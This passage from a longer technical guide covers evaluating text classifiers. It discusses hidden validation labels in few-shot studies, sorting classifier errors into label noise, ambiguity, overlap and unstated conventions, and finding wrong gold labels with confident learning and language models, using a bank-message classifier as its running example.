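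Šuppa and Kopčan used the first eight tasks, including their test sets, to develop the search, so its scores there are probably too high. But it also closed a median 72% of the gap on the five tasks they added after finishing it. The 97% for LoRA comes from a single training run per task and may be partly due to the model's size, since it has 27 billion parameters, far more than an encoder like DeBERTa.

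Most of what Jev was missing on these tasks could be learned from about a thousand labels. This result applies only to tasks where the zero-shot model had fallen short. A higher score can also mean that a method has learned the annotators' mistakes.

### Labels hidden in the choice of settings

The validation labels in that experiment are part of a wider problem. A few-shot method has many settings, such as the prompt, the number of training steps and the weight $w$ in the averaging example. Perez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier researchers had chosen these settings using large labelled sets without counting those labels in the budget.

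Perez and colleagues repeated the choice using only the few examples the method was supposed to have. One procedure was cross-validation, which trains on some examples, tests on the rest and then rotates them. Prompts chosen this way were only slightly better than random choices and much worse than those chosen with extra labels. ADAPET, then one of the best few-shot methods, lost 2% to 10% across eight tasks. Results also varied so much that the chosen model was often much worse than a randomly chosen one.

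A small validation set is unreliable for choosing between settings. Suppose a bank has 100 labelled messages and sets aside 20 to compare settings. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 20 messages has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20}$, or about 9 points, so a setting that is 3 points better will often look worse. With 1,000 validation messages, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, but the bank would need ten times as many labelled messages for validation alone as it had in total.

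Recent studies still use such sets, though many now disclose them. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and uses a formula to calculate a classifier on top of it. With 64 training labels, this method averaged 91.3% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.8% for fine-tuning the whole model and 91.9% for the best of three trained baselines. However, every method also used the same development set, which had 1,024 labelled examples for all but one dataset. The comparison is therefore fair, but the scores don't show what someone with only 64 labels could achieve.

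When a system retrieves its examples, the number in the prompt can also understate how much labelled data the system uses. The prompts that Mishra and colleagues used for political violence contained 20 examples, but the system picked those from 20,930 labelled reports.

In their main study, Iqbal and colleagues chose settings for the trained models using full development sets of 498 to 2,994 labelled examples, even when the training budget was 100. To measure how much these extra labels had helped, they repeated the experiment with 20% of each budget set aside to choose settings. With 100 labels on financial sentiment, DeBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 64.3 to 51.0. The ranges in which DeBERTa overtook Jev stayed the same, but Qwen with QLoRA now only drew level with Jev on CLINC150. The repeat also changed how long the models trained, so the extra labels may not account for all of the difference.

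To avoid this problem, the bank can hold out some old categories for validation, as in the zero-shot test, but give the classifier 20 examples of each and choose its settings on those categories. It should repeat this with several random draws of 20, since the best setting may change from draw to draw. It can then use all 20 messages about swallowed cards as examples.

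## Sorting errors into kinds

Suppose the bank tests its zero-shot classifier on 1,000 messages, and its predictions match 780 of the gold labels. The 220 mismatches may come from the model, the gold labels, the messages themselves or the way the bank defined its categories. A larger model won't correct a wrong gold label, and correcting gold labels won't separate two categories that cover the same complaint. Someone has to read the messages to find out which repairs are worth making.

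### Labelling the messages again

A random sample of 100 errors is enough for a rough estimate of how common each cause is. The bank should also draw 100 of the 780 answers marked correct and shuffle the two sets together, because reviewers who know that every answer was marked wrong may look for something odd in each message. The answers marked correct also need checking because a model can match a gold label that is wrong.

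Two people then separately label all 200 messages using only the written definitions. They see neither the gold label nor the prediction, since it is easy to justify a label after seeing it. Ideally, neither person helped produce the gold labels, because the original annotators may remember unwritten rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a project on statements about European summits in which trained coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43.

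For two readers, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels randomly at their own usual rates. Suppose they label 100 messages about missing cards as "swallowed" or "lost". One reader chooses "swallowed" 30 times, the other 20 times, and they agree on 86 messages. By chance, both would choose "swallowed" for 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of messages and "lost" for 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so $p_e$ is 0.62 and kappa is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63.

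Errors make up half of the audit sample but only 22% of the test set, so the bank should calculate kappa separately for the errors and the correct answers. A much lower value for the errors suggests people find many of those messages hard too. A high value doesn't prove the readers are right, since both may misunderstand a definition in the same way.

### Four questions in a fixed order

After labelling, the readers look at the gold label and the prediction. For each error, they answer four questions in order and stop at the first "yes". If every answer is "no", they conclude that the model misread the message.

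| Question | Verdict | How to test the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gold label wrong by the definitions? | Label noise | New readers relabel the message blind |
| Do informed readers differ because the message has two readings? | Ambiguity | Supply the missing fact and see whether they now agree |
| Do two labels both cover the message, with no consistent choice between them in the gold labels? | Semantic overlap | Merge the labels and measure kappa again |
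| Would a rule that the label does not state settle it? | Labelling convention | State the rule and rerun the model on new messages |
| (All four answers are "no") | Model misreading | Keep the labels and try a stronger model or a reworded message |

For example, the classifier puts "The machine in Lisbon ate my card" under "card swallowed by machine", but the gold label is "travel support", defined as "help for customers abroad". The message is clear, and both labels cover it. The readers therefore look up other messages about cards swallowed abroad. All of them are labelled "travel support", so the annotators followed a rule, and the readers classify the error as an unstated convention. If the gold labels had gone both ways, they would have classified it as overlap.

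An answer that no reader would defend, such as "exchange rate" for the Lisbon message, should count as a misreading even if something else, such as the gold label, is also wrong. Otherwise, a faulty label would hide the model's error.

The tests matter because each verdict is only a hypothesis about what would remove the error. Merging two labels always raises accuracy because it removes every error between them, so the bank should also check whether the readers agree better. Adding definitions can also help for more than one reason. When Bezerra and Amancio defined each citation category in a prompt with three examples, macro-F1 rose by 0.095 in one model and 0.028 in another. Their fuller prompt also gave an illustrative sentence for each category, so the gain may not come from the definitions alone.

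Tai and Li offer a rule of thumb for how many messages such a test needs. Suppose a new definition corrects $d$ of $n$ messages in a category and introduces no new errors. The improvement is $d/n$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{d}/n$, a ratio of about $\sqrt{d}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, this ratio must be about 2.8, so $d$ must be about 8. If the missing rule affects 8% of the category's messages, the bank needs about 100 new messages from that category.

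### From 78% to 87%, and back down

Say the bank's readers reach these verdicts on the 100 sampled errors:

| Cause | Errors in the sample | Estimate for all 220 | Share of the 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold label | 18 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Ambiguous message | 24 | 53 | 5.3% |
| Overlapping labels | 21 | 46 | 4.6% |
| Unstated convention | 22 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Model misreading | 15 | 33 | 3.3% |

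A model that never misread a message would therefore gain about 3 points, and stating the conventions could gain more than that. But each estimate is rough. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share $p$ from a sample of $n$:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.15$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs from about 9% to 23%. Applied to 220 errors, that is between 20 and 51 misreadings. (The range for this particular test set is somewhat narrower, because the readers have already seen nearly half of its errors.)

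The bank might count the model's answers as correct where the gold label was wrong or the message was ambiguous, since a competent reader would defend those answers. These cases make up 42% of the errors, or about 92 messages, so counting them as correct would raise accuracy from 78% to (780 + 92) / 1,000, or about 87%. Errors from unstated conventions would still count as errors, because the bank wants the Lisbon message to reach the travel team.

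But 87% is too high, because the bank has looked for bad gold labels only where they counted against the model. Suppose that among the 100 answers marked correct, the readers find 4 in which the model matched a wrong gold label, perhaps because the word "lost" misled both the annotator and the model. Four percent of 780 is 31 messages, which brings accuracy down to 84%. The interval for 4 in 100 runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, or from 12 to 77 messages, so even a low rate of wrong labels among the correct answers can cancel much of the correction.

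Ambiguous messages need the same treatment among correct answers and errors. If 10 of the 100 correct answers concern ambiguous messages, the model may simply have chosen the same label as the annotator in those cases. The bank could remove ambiguous messages from both groups, leaving about 869 messages, of which the model classifies about 710 (82%) correctly.

### An audit of sentiment in software engineering

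Programmers' comments are hard to sort by sentiment because so much of what programmers write is a report that something is broken. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain tested nine zero-shot setups on 1,917 comments, reviews and posts from seven datasets. The setups combined six models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo and an encoder trained on the sentiment of tweets, with different label wordings. All nine got the same 68 texts wrong. The two researchers assigned a cause to each of these errors:

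| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity in annotation: annotators perceive emotions differently | 41 | 60.3% |
| Polar facts: good or bad news in a neutral tone, as in "this doesn't work" | 15 | 22.1% |
| Politeness, as in "Thanks!" | 6 | 8.8% |
| Figurative language, such as irony | 3 | 4.4% |
| Pragmatics, such as reports of other people's opinions | 3 | 4.4% |

They sorted the errors independently, with a kappa of 0.71, and settled their disagreements by discussion. That kappa measures their agreement about causes and is little evidence of how well people agree on the sentiment of the texts. Alfayez and Binkhonain don't report having anyone relabel the 68 texts without the gold labels, which would have directly tested whether people disagree about them. The 60% is therefore two informed readers' estimate of where annotators would differ.

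Polar facts look more like a case of unstated convention. The meaning of "This doesn't work" is clear, but a project can choose to label it negative or neutral. In *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?*, Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2020) report that annotators of comments from Jira, a system for tracking software problems, often labelled such facts non-neutral, while other datasets treat them differently.

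The errors of trained classifiers fit this explanation. Alfayez and Binkhonain also trained five models on the datasets' own labels. Only one of the 15 polar facts was misclassified by all five, compared with 14 of the 41 cases the researchers attributed to subjectivity. A trained model can learn how bug reports are labelled in a dataset, but not which label an annotator will choose when there is no rule. This is only weak evidence, because with five models and at most three labels, at least one model will often be right by chance.

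### Errors that every model shares

The setup with the fewest errors misclassified 421 texts, so the 68 shared errors make up only 16% of its failures. Alfayez and Binkhonain conclude that subjectivity and polar facts are the main causes of zero-shot errors, but they did not categorise the other 353.

Selecting errors that all models share favours causes outside the models, such as wrong gold labels. If each of nine models independently has a 30% chance of misreading a difficult sentence, all nine misread it about twice in 100,000 cases. If the gold label is wrong and each model independently has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, all nine contradict the label in 39% of cases. Real models make similar mistakes, so the difference is smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

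The category scheme comes from Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile (2018), in *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research*, who examined only texts that all their tools got wrong. Uddin, Guéhénuc and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of an Ensemble*, chose instead to study 159 texts that at least one tool had classified correctly. They attributed no errors to subjectivity or polar facts, but they found general errors, politeness and problems of context, along with two causes missing from the original scheme: words whose sentiment is specific to software, and texts with mixed sentiment.

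Shares also vary widely between audits that use the scheme. "General error" covers failures to recognise ordinary signs of sentiment, so it comes closest to a plain misreading. Zhang, Irsan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2023), applied the scheme to errors shared by three language models:

| Audit | Errors | General error | Subjectivity | Polar facts |
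|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novielli, Calefato and colleagues | 315 | 68% | 11% | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 46, shared by three models | 17% | 28% | 35% |
| Alfayez and Binkhonain | 68, shared by nine setups | 0% | 60% | 22% |

The fall in general errors could be due to better models, the stricter selection, the different datasets or the different raters. None of these percentages can be taken as the usual share of apparent classifier errors that are actually annotators' mistakes.

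### Audits of language models

Tai and Li audit Llama-3.3-70B on two political science tasks, using the codebooks (annotators' written instructions) as label definitions. They first look for categories with unusually low scores or a large gap between precision and recall. They then locate the errors with a confusion matrix, which counts every combination of gold label and prediction. For each error pattern, they read five to ten texts and choose one of four verdicts: the model ignored a clear rule, the gold labels are wrong, the codebook has a defect that clearer wording can fix, or the boundary needs a new rule that experts must decide. They rewrite the codebook only if most of the texts they read reveal the same defect in it.

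In reports of political violence in Pakistan, the model did worst on the category "Other". It correctly labeled 42% of the reports in that category and labeled another 30% as assassinations. Tai and Li traced this to the codebook, which defined "Other" mainly by what it was not and counted any body found with bullet wounds as an assassination. They revised it to state what belongs in "Other" and to limit assassination to victims whom the killers had deliberately singled out.

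On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The score for riots rose from 0.725 to 0.771, although nobody had edited that entry. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so the repair helped specific categories but barely changed the overall score. The researchers did not revise a third weak category, government attacks on civilians, because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different gold labels.

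The diagnosis depended partly on the model. The new wording also helped Gemma-4-31B with "Other". But on the statements about European summits, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 score for shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. A definition that seems defective when tested on one model may be adequate for another, so the bank should test a rewrite on the model it will use. Tai and Li also warn that a higher score shows only that the new wording makes the gold labels easier to reproduce, not that the labels are right.

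Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, came closer to the blind labelling described above. They gave two education graduate students the same instructions as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 and had them label 40 texts for each of four tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a pupil's remark. The students had not helped to make the gold labels. If they erred at a rate $h$ and the model at a rate $m$, the study attributed this part of the model's error rate to the task itself:

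$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

Xu and colleagues applied the formula separately to near misses, which were one step away on the rating scale, and to larger errors. The part of the error due to the task differed by less than one point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, while the rest fell. They take this as evidence that better models remove errors caused by the model but not those caused by ambiguity.

The formula would produce much of that pattern by itself. If people err on 10% of texts and the model on 40%, the formula assigns 8 points of the model's error to the task and 32 to the model. If the model's error rate falls to 30%, the task's part falls by half a point and the model's by 9.5, regardless of which errors the better model avoided. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model erred on the same texts, although the study had the labels to check this. A bank with two blind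 readers doesn't need the formula, because it can look at each message.

### Verdicts that depend on the order, the reader or the model

One cause often produces another. Overlapping labels make readers disagree, and an unclear message makes a tired annotator choose the wrong label. The software audits have this problem with politeness. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Sentiment Detection Tools for Software Engineering* (2023) describes polite sentences as the most vulnerable to subjective annotation and notes that the Jira dataset labels thanks as positive, so an error on "Thanks!" could be classed as politeness, subjectivity or an unstated convention.

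Asking the questions in a fixed order makes the readers consistent, but the order affects the totals. If 10 of the bank's 24 ambiguous errors also involve overlapping labels, asking about overlap first changes the counts from 24 ambiguous and 21 overlapping to 14 and 31. The readers should record every cause that applies and report the totals under both orders. Catch-all categories hide the cause of an error. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) puts ambiguous definitions, ambiguous texts and failures to read the model's output into one residual group, although these need different repairs.

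Hindsight is harder to avoid. A rule can look obvious to someone who already knows the intended answer, and the reviewers in the audit by Tai and Li saw the gold label and prediction while judging whether the codebook was clear. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one author checked, for each category, 60 random passages in which a language model had said the category was present. The author judged each passage by the definition alone but read the model's explanation to find the relevant words, which, according to the paper, may have pulled the judgements towards the model's view. There is a similar risk when one person proposes causes and another reviews them, as in *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020), because the reviewer sees the first answer.

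Some researchers let a language model assign causes to the errors. In *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), Llama 3.3-70B labelled sections of clinical notes and then sorted its own errors. One category, "valid local interpretation", was for predictions that the text could justify. A model that misread a passage once will probably misread it again, so it can wrongly label its misreadings as valid interpretations.

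*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) uses a language model to describe the error in each faulty answer and group the descriptions into a report. The paper deals with generated text, but the same method would work for classification. In one comparison, the human categories included ambiguous questions, but none of the model's category names mentioned ambiguity. Having a model draft the categories and sort the errors can save time when there are thousands of them, if people independently sort a random sample and the bank reports the agreement (kappa) between the human and model results.

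### What error-analysis tools offer

Software can do the searching and counting in an audit. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source tool of the same name, from the software company ServiceNow, that tags texts worth reviewing. The tool marks texts whose nearest neighbours in an embedding space have a different gold label, which can indicate overlapping classes or a labelling mistake. It also makes small edits that preserve a text's meaning and marks any text whose prediction changes, which is a direct test for misreading. Near misses, where the classifier almost chose the right label, often point to overlapping classes. Other errors more often point to labelling mistakes or badly defined classes.

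Azimuth has a field for recording what to do with each text, including relabelling it or merging its class with another. Auditors could record their verdicts in this field, but they would have to do the blind labelling outside Azimuth first, because it shows labels and predictions together.

A classifier with 77 labels can confuse 2,926 different pairs, too many to inspect one by one. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemLa, a tool for such label sets. It plots all texts on a map of the model's embedding space, lists confused pairs by frequency and lets the user compare the words typical of two labels.

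SemLa also shows which words influenced a prediction, using several measures side by side because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If a tool highlights "lost" in a misclassified message, the bank should still replace the word and see whether the prediction changes. Battogtokh and colleagues evaluated SemLa through case studies and interviews with experts. The experts found it useful, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped users identify the causes of errors more accurately.

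*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) also automates the repair. The system finds the label pairs that a language model confuses on labelled training texts, ensures that both labels are among the candidates for a new text, and uses the misclassified examples to generate rules for telling the labels apart. These rules resemble the boundary rules of Wu and colleagues, which came from the label names alone. A generated rule may well recover an unstated convention that caused the errors. But if the gold labels are wrong, the system will generate rules to fit the annotators' mistakes, so a person should sort the errors before the system uses them.

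## Wrong gold labels and ambiguous texts

A classifier's defensible answer can count as an error because the gold label is wrong or because the text is ambiguous. A bank can correct a wrong label, but a customer message that could describe either a card swallowed by an ATM or a lost card has no single correct label.

### How much wrong labels lower a score

Let $a$ be a classifier's true accuracy and $e$ the share of gold labels that are wrong. If the classifier is equally accurate on texts with right and wrong labels, then both classifier and label are right on a share $a(1-e)$ of the texts, and this is roughly the measured accuracy. With $a = 0.92$ and $e = 0.05$, the texts divide as follows:

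| | Gold label right | Gold label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 87.4% (counted as correct) | 4.6% (counted as errors) |
| Classifier wrong | 7.6% (counted as errors) | 0.4% (usually counted as errors) |

The measured accuracy is 87.4%, and over a third of the counted errors (4.6 of 12.6 percentage points) are correct answers. The formula is approximate because the classifier and the annotator sometimes make the same mistake, which the test counts as correct. With only two labels, they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, so the measured accuracy would be 87.8%.

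Wrong labels distort the apparent errors of a good classifier most. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 10% of the errors counted against a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% are correct answers. At a true accuracy of 99%, the share is 83%, so most of the "errors" a developer reads are the annotators' mistakes. As long as the classifiers' errors are independent of the annotators', wrong labels don't change which of two models scores higher, but they shrink a true lead of 10 points to 9.5.

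### Mistakes that a trained classifier learns

Independence fails when the annotators repeat a mistake. A classifier trained on their labels can learn the mistake, and the test then rewards it for repeating it. Let $c$ be the classifier's accuracy on texts with right labels, and $r$ the share of mislabelled texts to which it gives the same wrong label as the annotators:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = c\,(1-e) + r\,e$$

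Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and a trained classifier and a zero-shot classifier each get 92% of the correctly labelled texts right. The zero-shot classifier also gets 92% of the mislabelled texts right and never repeats the annotators' mistakes. The trained classifier repeats those mistakes on 76% of the mislabelled texts and gets 16% right.

| | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
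| Trained | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Zero-shot | 87.4% | 92.0% |

The trained classifier appears to lead by 3.8 points but is really 4 points behind (3.8 before rounding).

The figures of 76% and 16% come from a real model, LayoutLMv3. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label in a set of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from tobacco companies' files, and found 10.5% of the labels faulty. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the others belonged in a different one. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, gave the old label to 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages relabeled in the review and the corrected label to 15.7%.

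Classifiers learned some absurd mistakes from wrong labels. The collection contains placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels.

The audit also compared trained models with zero-shot ones. BERT and Jev both classified text that software had extracted from the pages:

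| Test labels | BERT | Jev, zero-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 67.0% | 25.3 |
| Corrected | 93.1% | 72.3% | 20.8 |
| Corrected, with BERT retrained on corrected labels | 95.7% | 72.3% | 23.4 |

The published accuracies imply that Jev classified slightly more than half of the relabelled pages correctly and BERT about a quarter. On pages whose original label was correct, BERT scored 95.3% and Jev 72.9%. The original labels therefore made Jev look weaker than it was, but by less than a fifth of the gap between the models. Part of the change also comes from the 3,553 pages that the auditors removed because they had no single correct label.

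*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) provides a second test, in image recognition. When researchers corrected ImageNet's labels, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 each gained 5 to 6 points, while the two strongest models trained on ImageNet gained 0.7 and 0.05 points. A related pattern appears in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), where larger trained image models matched the original labels of mislabelled pictures more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. These pictures were too few to change the overall ranking of the models.

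A zero-shot model can still share the annotators' mistakes, especially if its pretraining text included the dataset.

### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Relabelling every text is expensive, so researchers look for ways to find the suspicious labels first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare the gold labels with a model's probabilities, using a separate threshold for each label. The threshold for label $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the $n_j$ texts that carry it:

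$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p(j \mid x)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for "card swallowed by machine" and 0.80 for "lost or stolen card". If a message is labelled "lost or stolen card" but the model gives "card swallowed by machine" a probability of 0.65, the method counts the message as a likely error. If a message is labelled "card swallowed by machine" and the model gives "lost or stolen card" 0.75, the method doesn't count it, even though 0.75 is the highest probability for that message. The threshold for "lost or stolen card" is higher because the model often gives that label high probabilities. If a message passes several thresholds, the method uses whichever of those labels has the highest probability.

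The method then tabulates the messages that passed a threshold. Suppose 100 messages carry the label "swallowed" and 300 carry "lost":

| Gold label | Counted as swallowed | Counted as lost | Scaled to all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed (100) | 45 | 5 | 90 and 10 |
| Lost (300) | 20 | 180 | 30 and 270 |

Another 150 messages passed neither threshold. Scaling each row up to its full number of messages gives an estimate of 10 + 30 = 40 wrong labels out of 400, or 10%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller subtract the highest probability of any other label from the gold label's probability, then flag the 40 messages with the lowest results. People then check the flagged messages. Across the ten datasets in that study, crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors on average.

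The method assumes that the chance of mislabelling a text depends only on its true class. This is doubtful for customer messages, since an annotator is more likely to mislabel a rambling complaint than a plain one about the same problem.

Confident learning can use probabilities from any model that did not train on the labels being checked. A model that did train on them can memorise a wrong label and then give it a high probability. Researchers usually avoid this by cross-validation, which a zero-shot model does not need because it has not trained on the labels. Confident learning's thresholds also adjust if a zero-shot model gives a badly named category low probabilities throughout.

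A zero-shot model contradicts wrong labels, but it also contradicts labels that follow an unstated rule, such as filing every message about a card swallowed abroad under "travel support". Confident learning could flag those labels as mistakes too.

The audit of scanned pages tested confident learning with eleven trained models. The method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, while human reviewers had found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, detected the fewest label errors because it had learned to reproduce them.

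The auditors didn't run confident learning on zero-shot probabilities, but Jev's published accuracies are enough to work out what would happen if someone flagged every page where Jev disagreed with the label:

| Method | Share of faulty labels found | Share of flagged labels that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning with trained models | 11–23% | 40–57% |
| Any disagreement with a trained model | 24–38% | 38–53% |
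| Any disagreement with zero-shot Jev | 77% | 28% |

Jev would find most of the faulty labels, but someone would have to check 13,200 pages, a third of the test set. A trained model gives a shorter list with fewer false alarms. The trained model would probably find a larger share of the errors in a dataset where they were rare mistakes, because these are harder to learn than repeated ones.

### Suspected errors in BANKING77

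Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, became suspicious of the bank dataset when their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. Confident learning, using a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, flagged 965 of the 10,003 training messages. A search for pairs of messages with different labels but a cosine similarity above 0.85 flagged 590. Together, the two methods flagged 1,428 messages, or 14% of the training set.

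Some of the labels are plainly wrong, such as "contactless not working" for "how many days processing new card?" Others are less clear. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled "card delivery estimate". The problem here seems to be that the two labels are too similar. Ying and Thomas did not check the flagged messages by hand, so 14% is the share of suspected errors, not a measured error rate. The two methods also rarely agreed. Only 127 messages were flagged by both methods, which suggested different corrections for 47 of them.

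If the test labels are about as good as the training labels, random mistakes can't account for most of the 14%, since the trained classifier tested by Rafe and Das agreed with 95.0% of the test labels. Bertsch and colleagues reached 94.3% on a sample of 250 test messages by putting similar labelled examples in the prompt. Most of the suspect labels must therefore be either correct or wrong in a consistent way that a model can learn from examples.

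Ying and Thomas removed the flagged messages instead of correcting them, and a classifier's accuracy in cross-validation rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. The rise doesn't show how much the wrong labels had lowered the score, because they removed the messages from the test portions as well as the training portions. They had flagged the messages using confident learning with the same kind of classifier on the same kind of embeddings, so many were messages that such a classifier gets wrong. Removing them would raise the score even if every label were right. The classifier made about 1,180 errors before the removal and about 650 after, so if the removed messages included about 530 of the original errors, that would explain the whole rise.

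A fairer test would correct the labels by hand and score a zero-shot model on the same messages with the original and corrected labels. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the model's shortfall on BANKING77 comes from wrong labels.

### Language models that check the labels

Strong language models can flag possibly wrong labels without any training on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to judge whether a text was consistent with a source, such as a summary with its article. They ran each model with four prompts and averaged the probabilities. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, and two of the researchers relabelled every example where the averaged prediction disagreed with the original label. They worked separately, without seeing the original labels or the models'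 answers, and then discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

When the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong in 28% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. When they disagreed with confidence above 95%, the label was wrong in more than two thirds of cases. The samples were small, so the error rates in the full datasets are uncertain. For BEGIN, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 15.8%. Individual language models scored up to 15% higher with the corrected labels.

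Some of that increase is real, but the correction could only help the combined models. Nahum and colleagues checked only labels that the combined models disagreed with, and there were only two possible answers, so every correction changed a label to the models' answer. On BEGIN, this implies that the combined models' measured accuracy rose from 66% to 87%.

As in the bank's own audit, checking only the disagreements misses the mistakes that the model and the annotators share. This can also distort a comparison between two models. For example, the bank might have 1,000 messages with two possible labels, where 50 gold labels are wrong. A model classifies 855 of the 950 correctly labelled messages correctly. On the other 50, it is right 20 times and repeats the annotators' mistake 30 times. Its true accuracy is therefore 87.5%. Reviewers then check every message where the model and the gold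 label disagree, and they make no mistakes. They correct 20 labels, but the 30 shared mistakes still count as correct answers. The model's score becomes (855 + 20 + 30) / 1,000, or 90.5%, which is 3 points too high.

A competing model with the same true accuracy might get those 30 messages right. The test would count these correct answers as errors, giving the competing model a score of 84.5%. The two models are equally accurate, but the one that helped to correct the labels scores 6 points higher.

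The bias grows if reviewers can see the model's answer and sometimes accept it too readily, and it grows further if nobody reviews the corrections. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) examined a version of CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names in news stories, that other researchers had corrected mostly by algorithm. Many of the corrections were wrong, and many real errors remained.

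Blind checks of some answers marked correct, as in the bank's audit, reduce the problem. The bank should also avoid comparing the model that helped with the labels to models that didn't. A different model from the same developer may share its mistakes, so it isn't an independent check either.

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that label error rates above 20% probably come more from defective annotation guidelines than from careless annotators. It relabelled datasets for tasks such as judging a writer's stance, and found markedly higher scores on the corrected labels. When guidelines are defective, correcting a label means applying a new guideline, so whether the old label was wrong depends on which guideline one accepts.

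### Texts that readers disagree about

A single gold label can't reveal that a text is ambiguous. The bank has to ask several people to label it separately. If 60% of readers would choose "card swallowed by machine" for a message and 40% "lost or stolen card", we can measure their disagreement by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k = -0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 0.4 \log_2 0.4 = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of readers who choose label $k$. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees. With two labels, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when readers split equally. A 60/40 split is close to that maximum, at 0.97 bits, while a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

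With only a few readers, the observed split can be misleading. If five people read the 60/40 message, they will all agree about 9% of the time, and the message will look clear. In 32% of cases, the majority will choose the label that most readers would reject.

Careless reading can also make a clear message look ambiguous. If each of five readers has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one of two labels, at least two of them will get a clear message wrong about 8% of the time. Asking more people to label the messages with split votes helps distinguish careless reading from ambiguity. The new readers should mostly agree on a clear message but split again on an ambiguous one. They will also split if the labels overlap, however clear the message is.

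Researchers sometimes count disagreement as label error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed each flagged text to five crowd workers, who could choose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original alone. These are the results for their three text datasets:

| Dataset | Labels counted as errors | Majority for the suggested label | No majority for any answer |
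|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82 | 22 | 43 |
| IMDB film reviews | 725 | 173 | 552 |
| Amazon reviews (sample) | 732 | 302 | 430 |

The reported error rate for IMDB is 2.9%, but the workers agreed on a different label for only 0.7% of the reviews. In the other cases, the workers either found the review ambiguous or read it carelessly, and five votes are too few to tell which. The number of ambiguous reviews could be much higher, because the workers saw only the texts that confident learning had flagged.

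### One label or the whole distribution

When readers disagree about a text, the bank can settle on one label, drop the text from the test, or keep the distribution of answers. Nahum and colleagues settled on one label by having their experts discuss each disagreement. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller dropped texts when the workers couldn't agree on a single correct label, because it was unclear what accuracy would mean for such texts.

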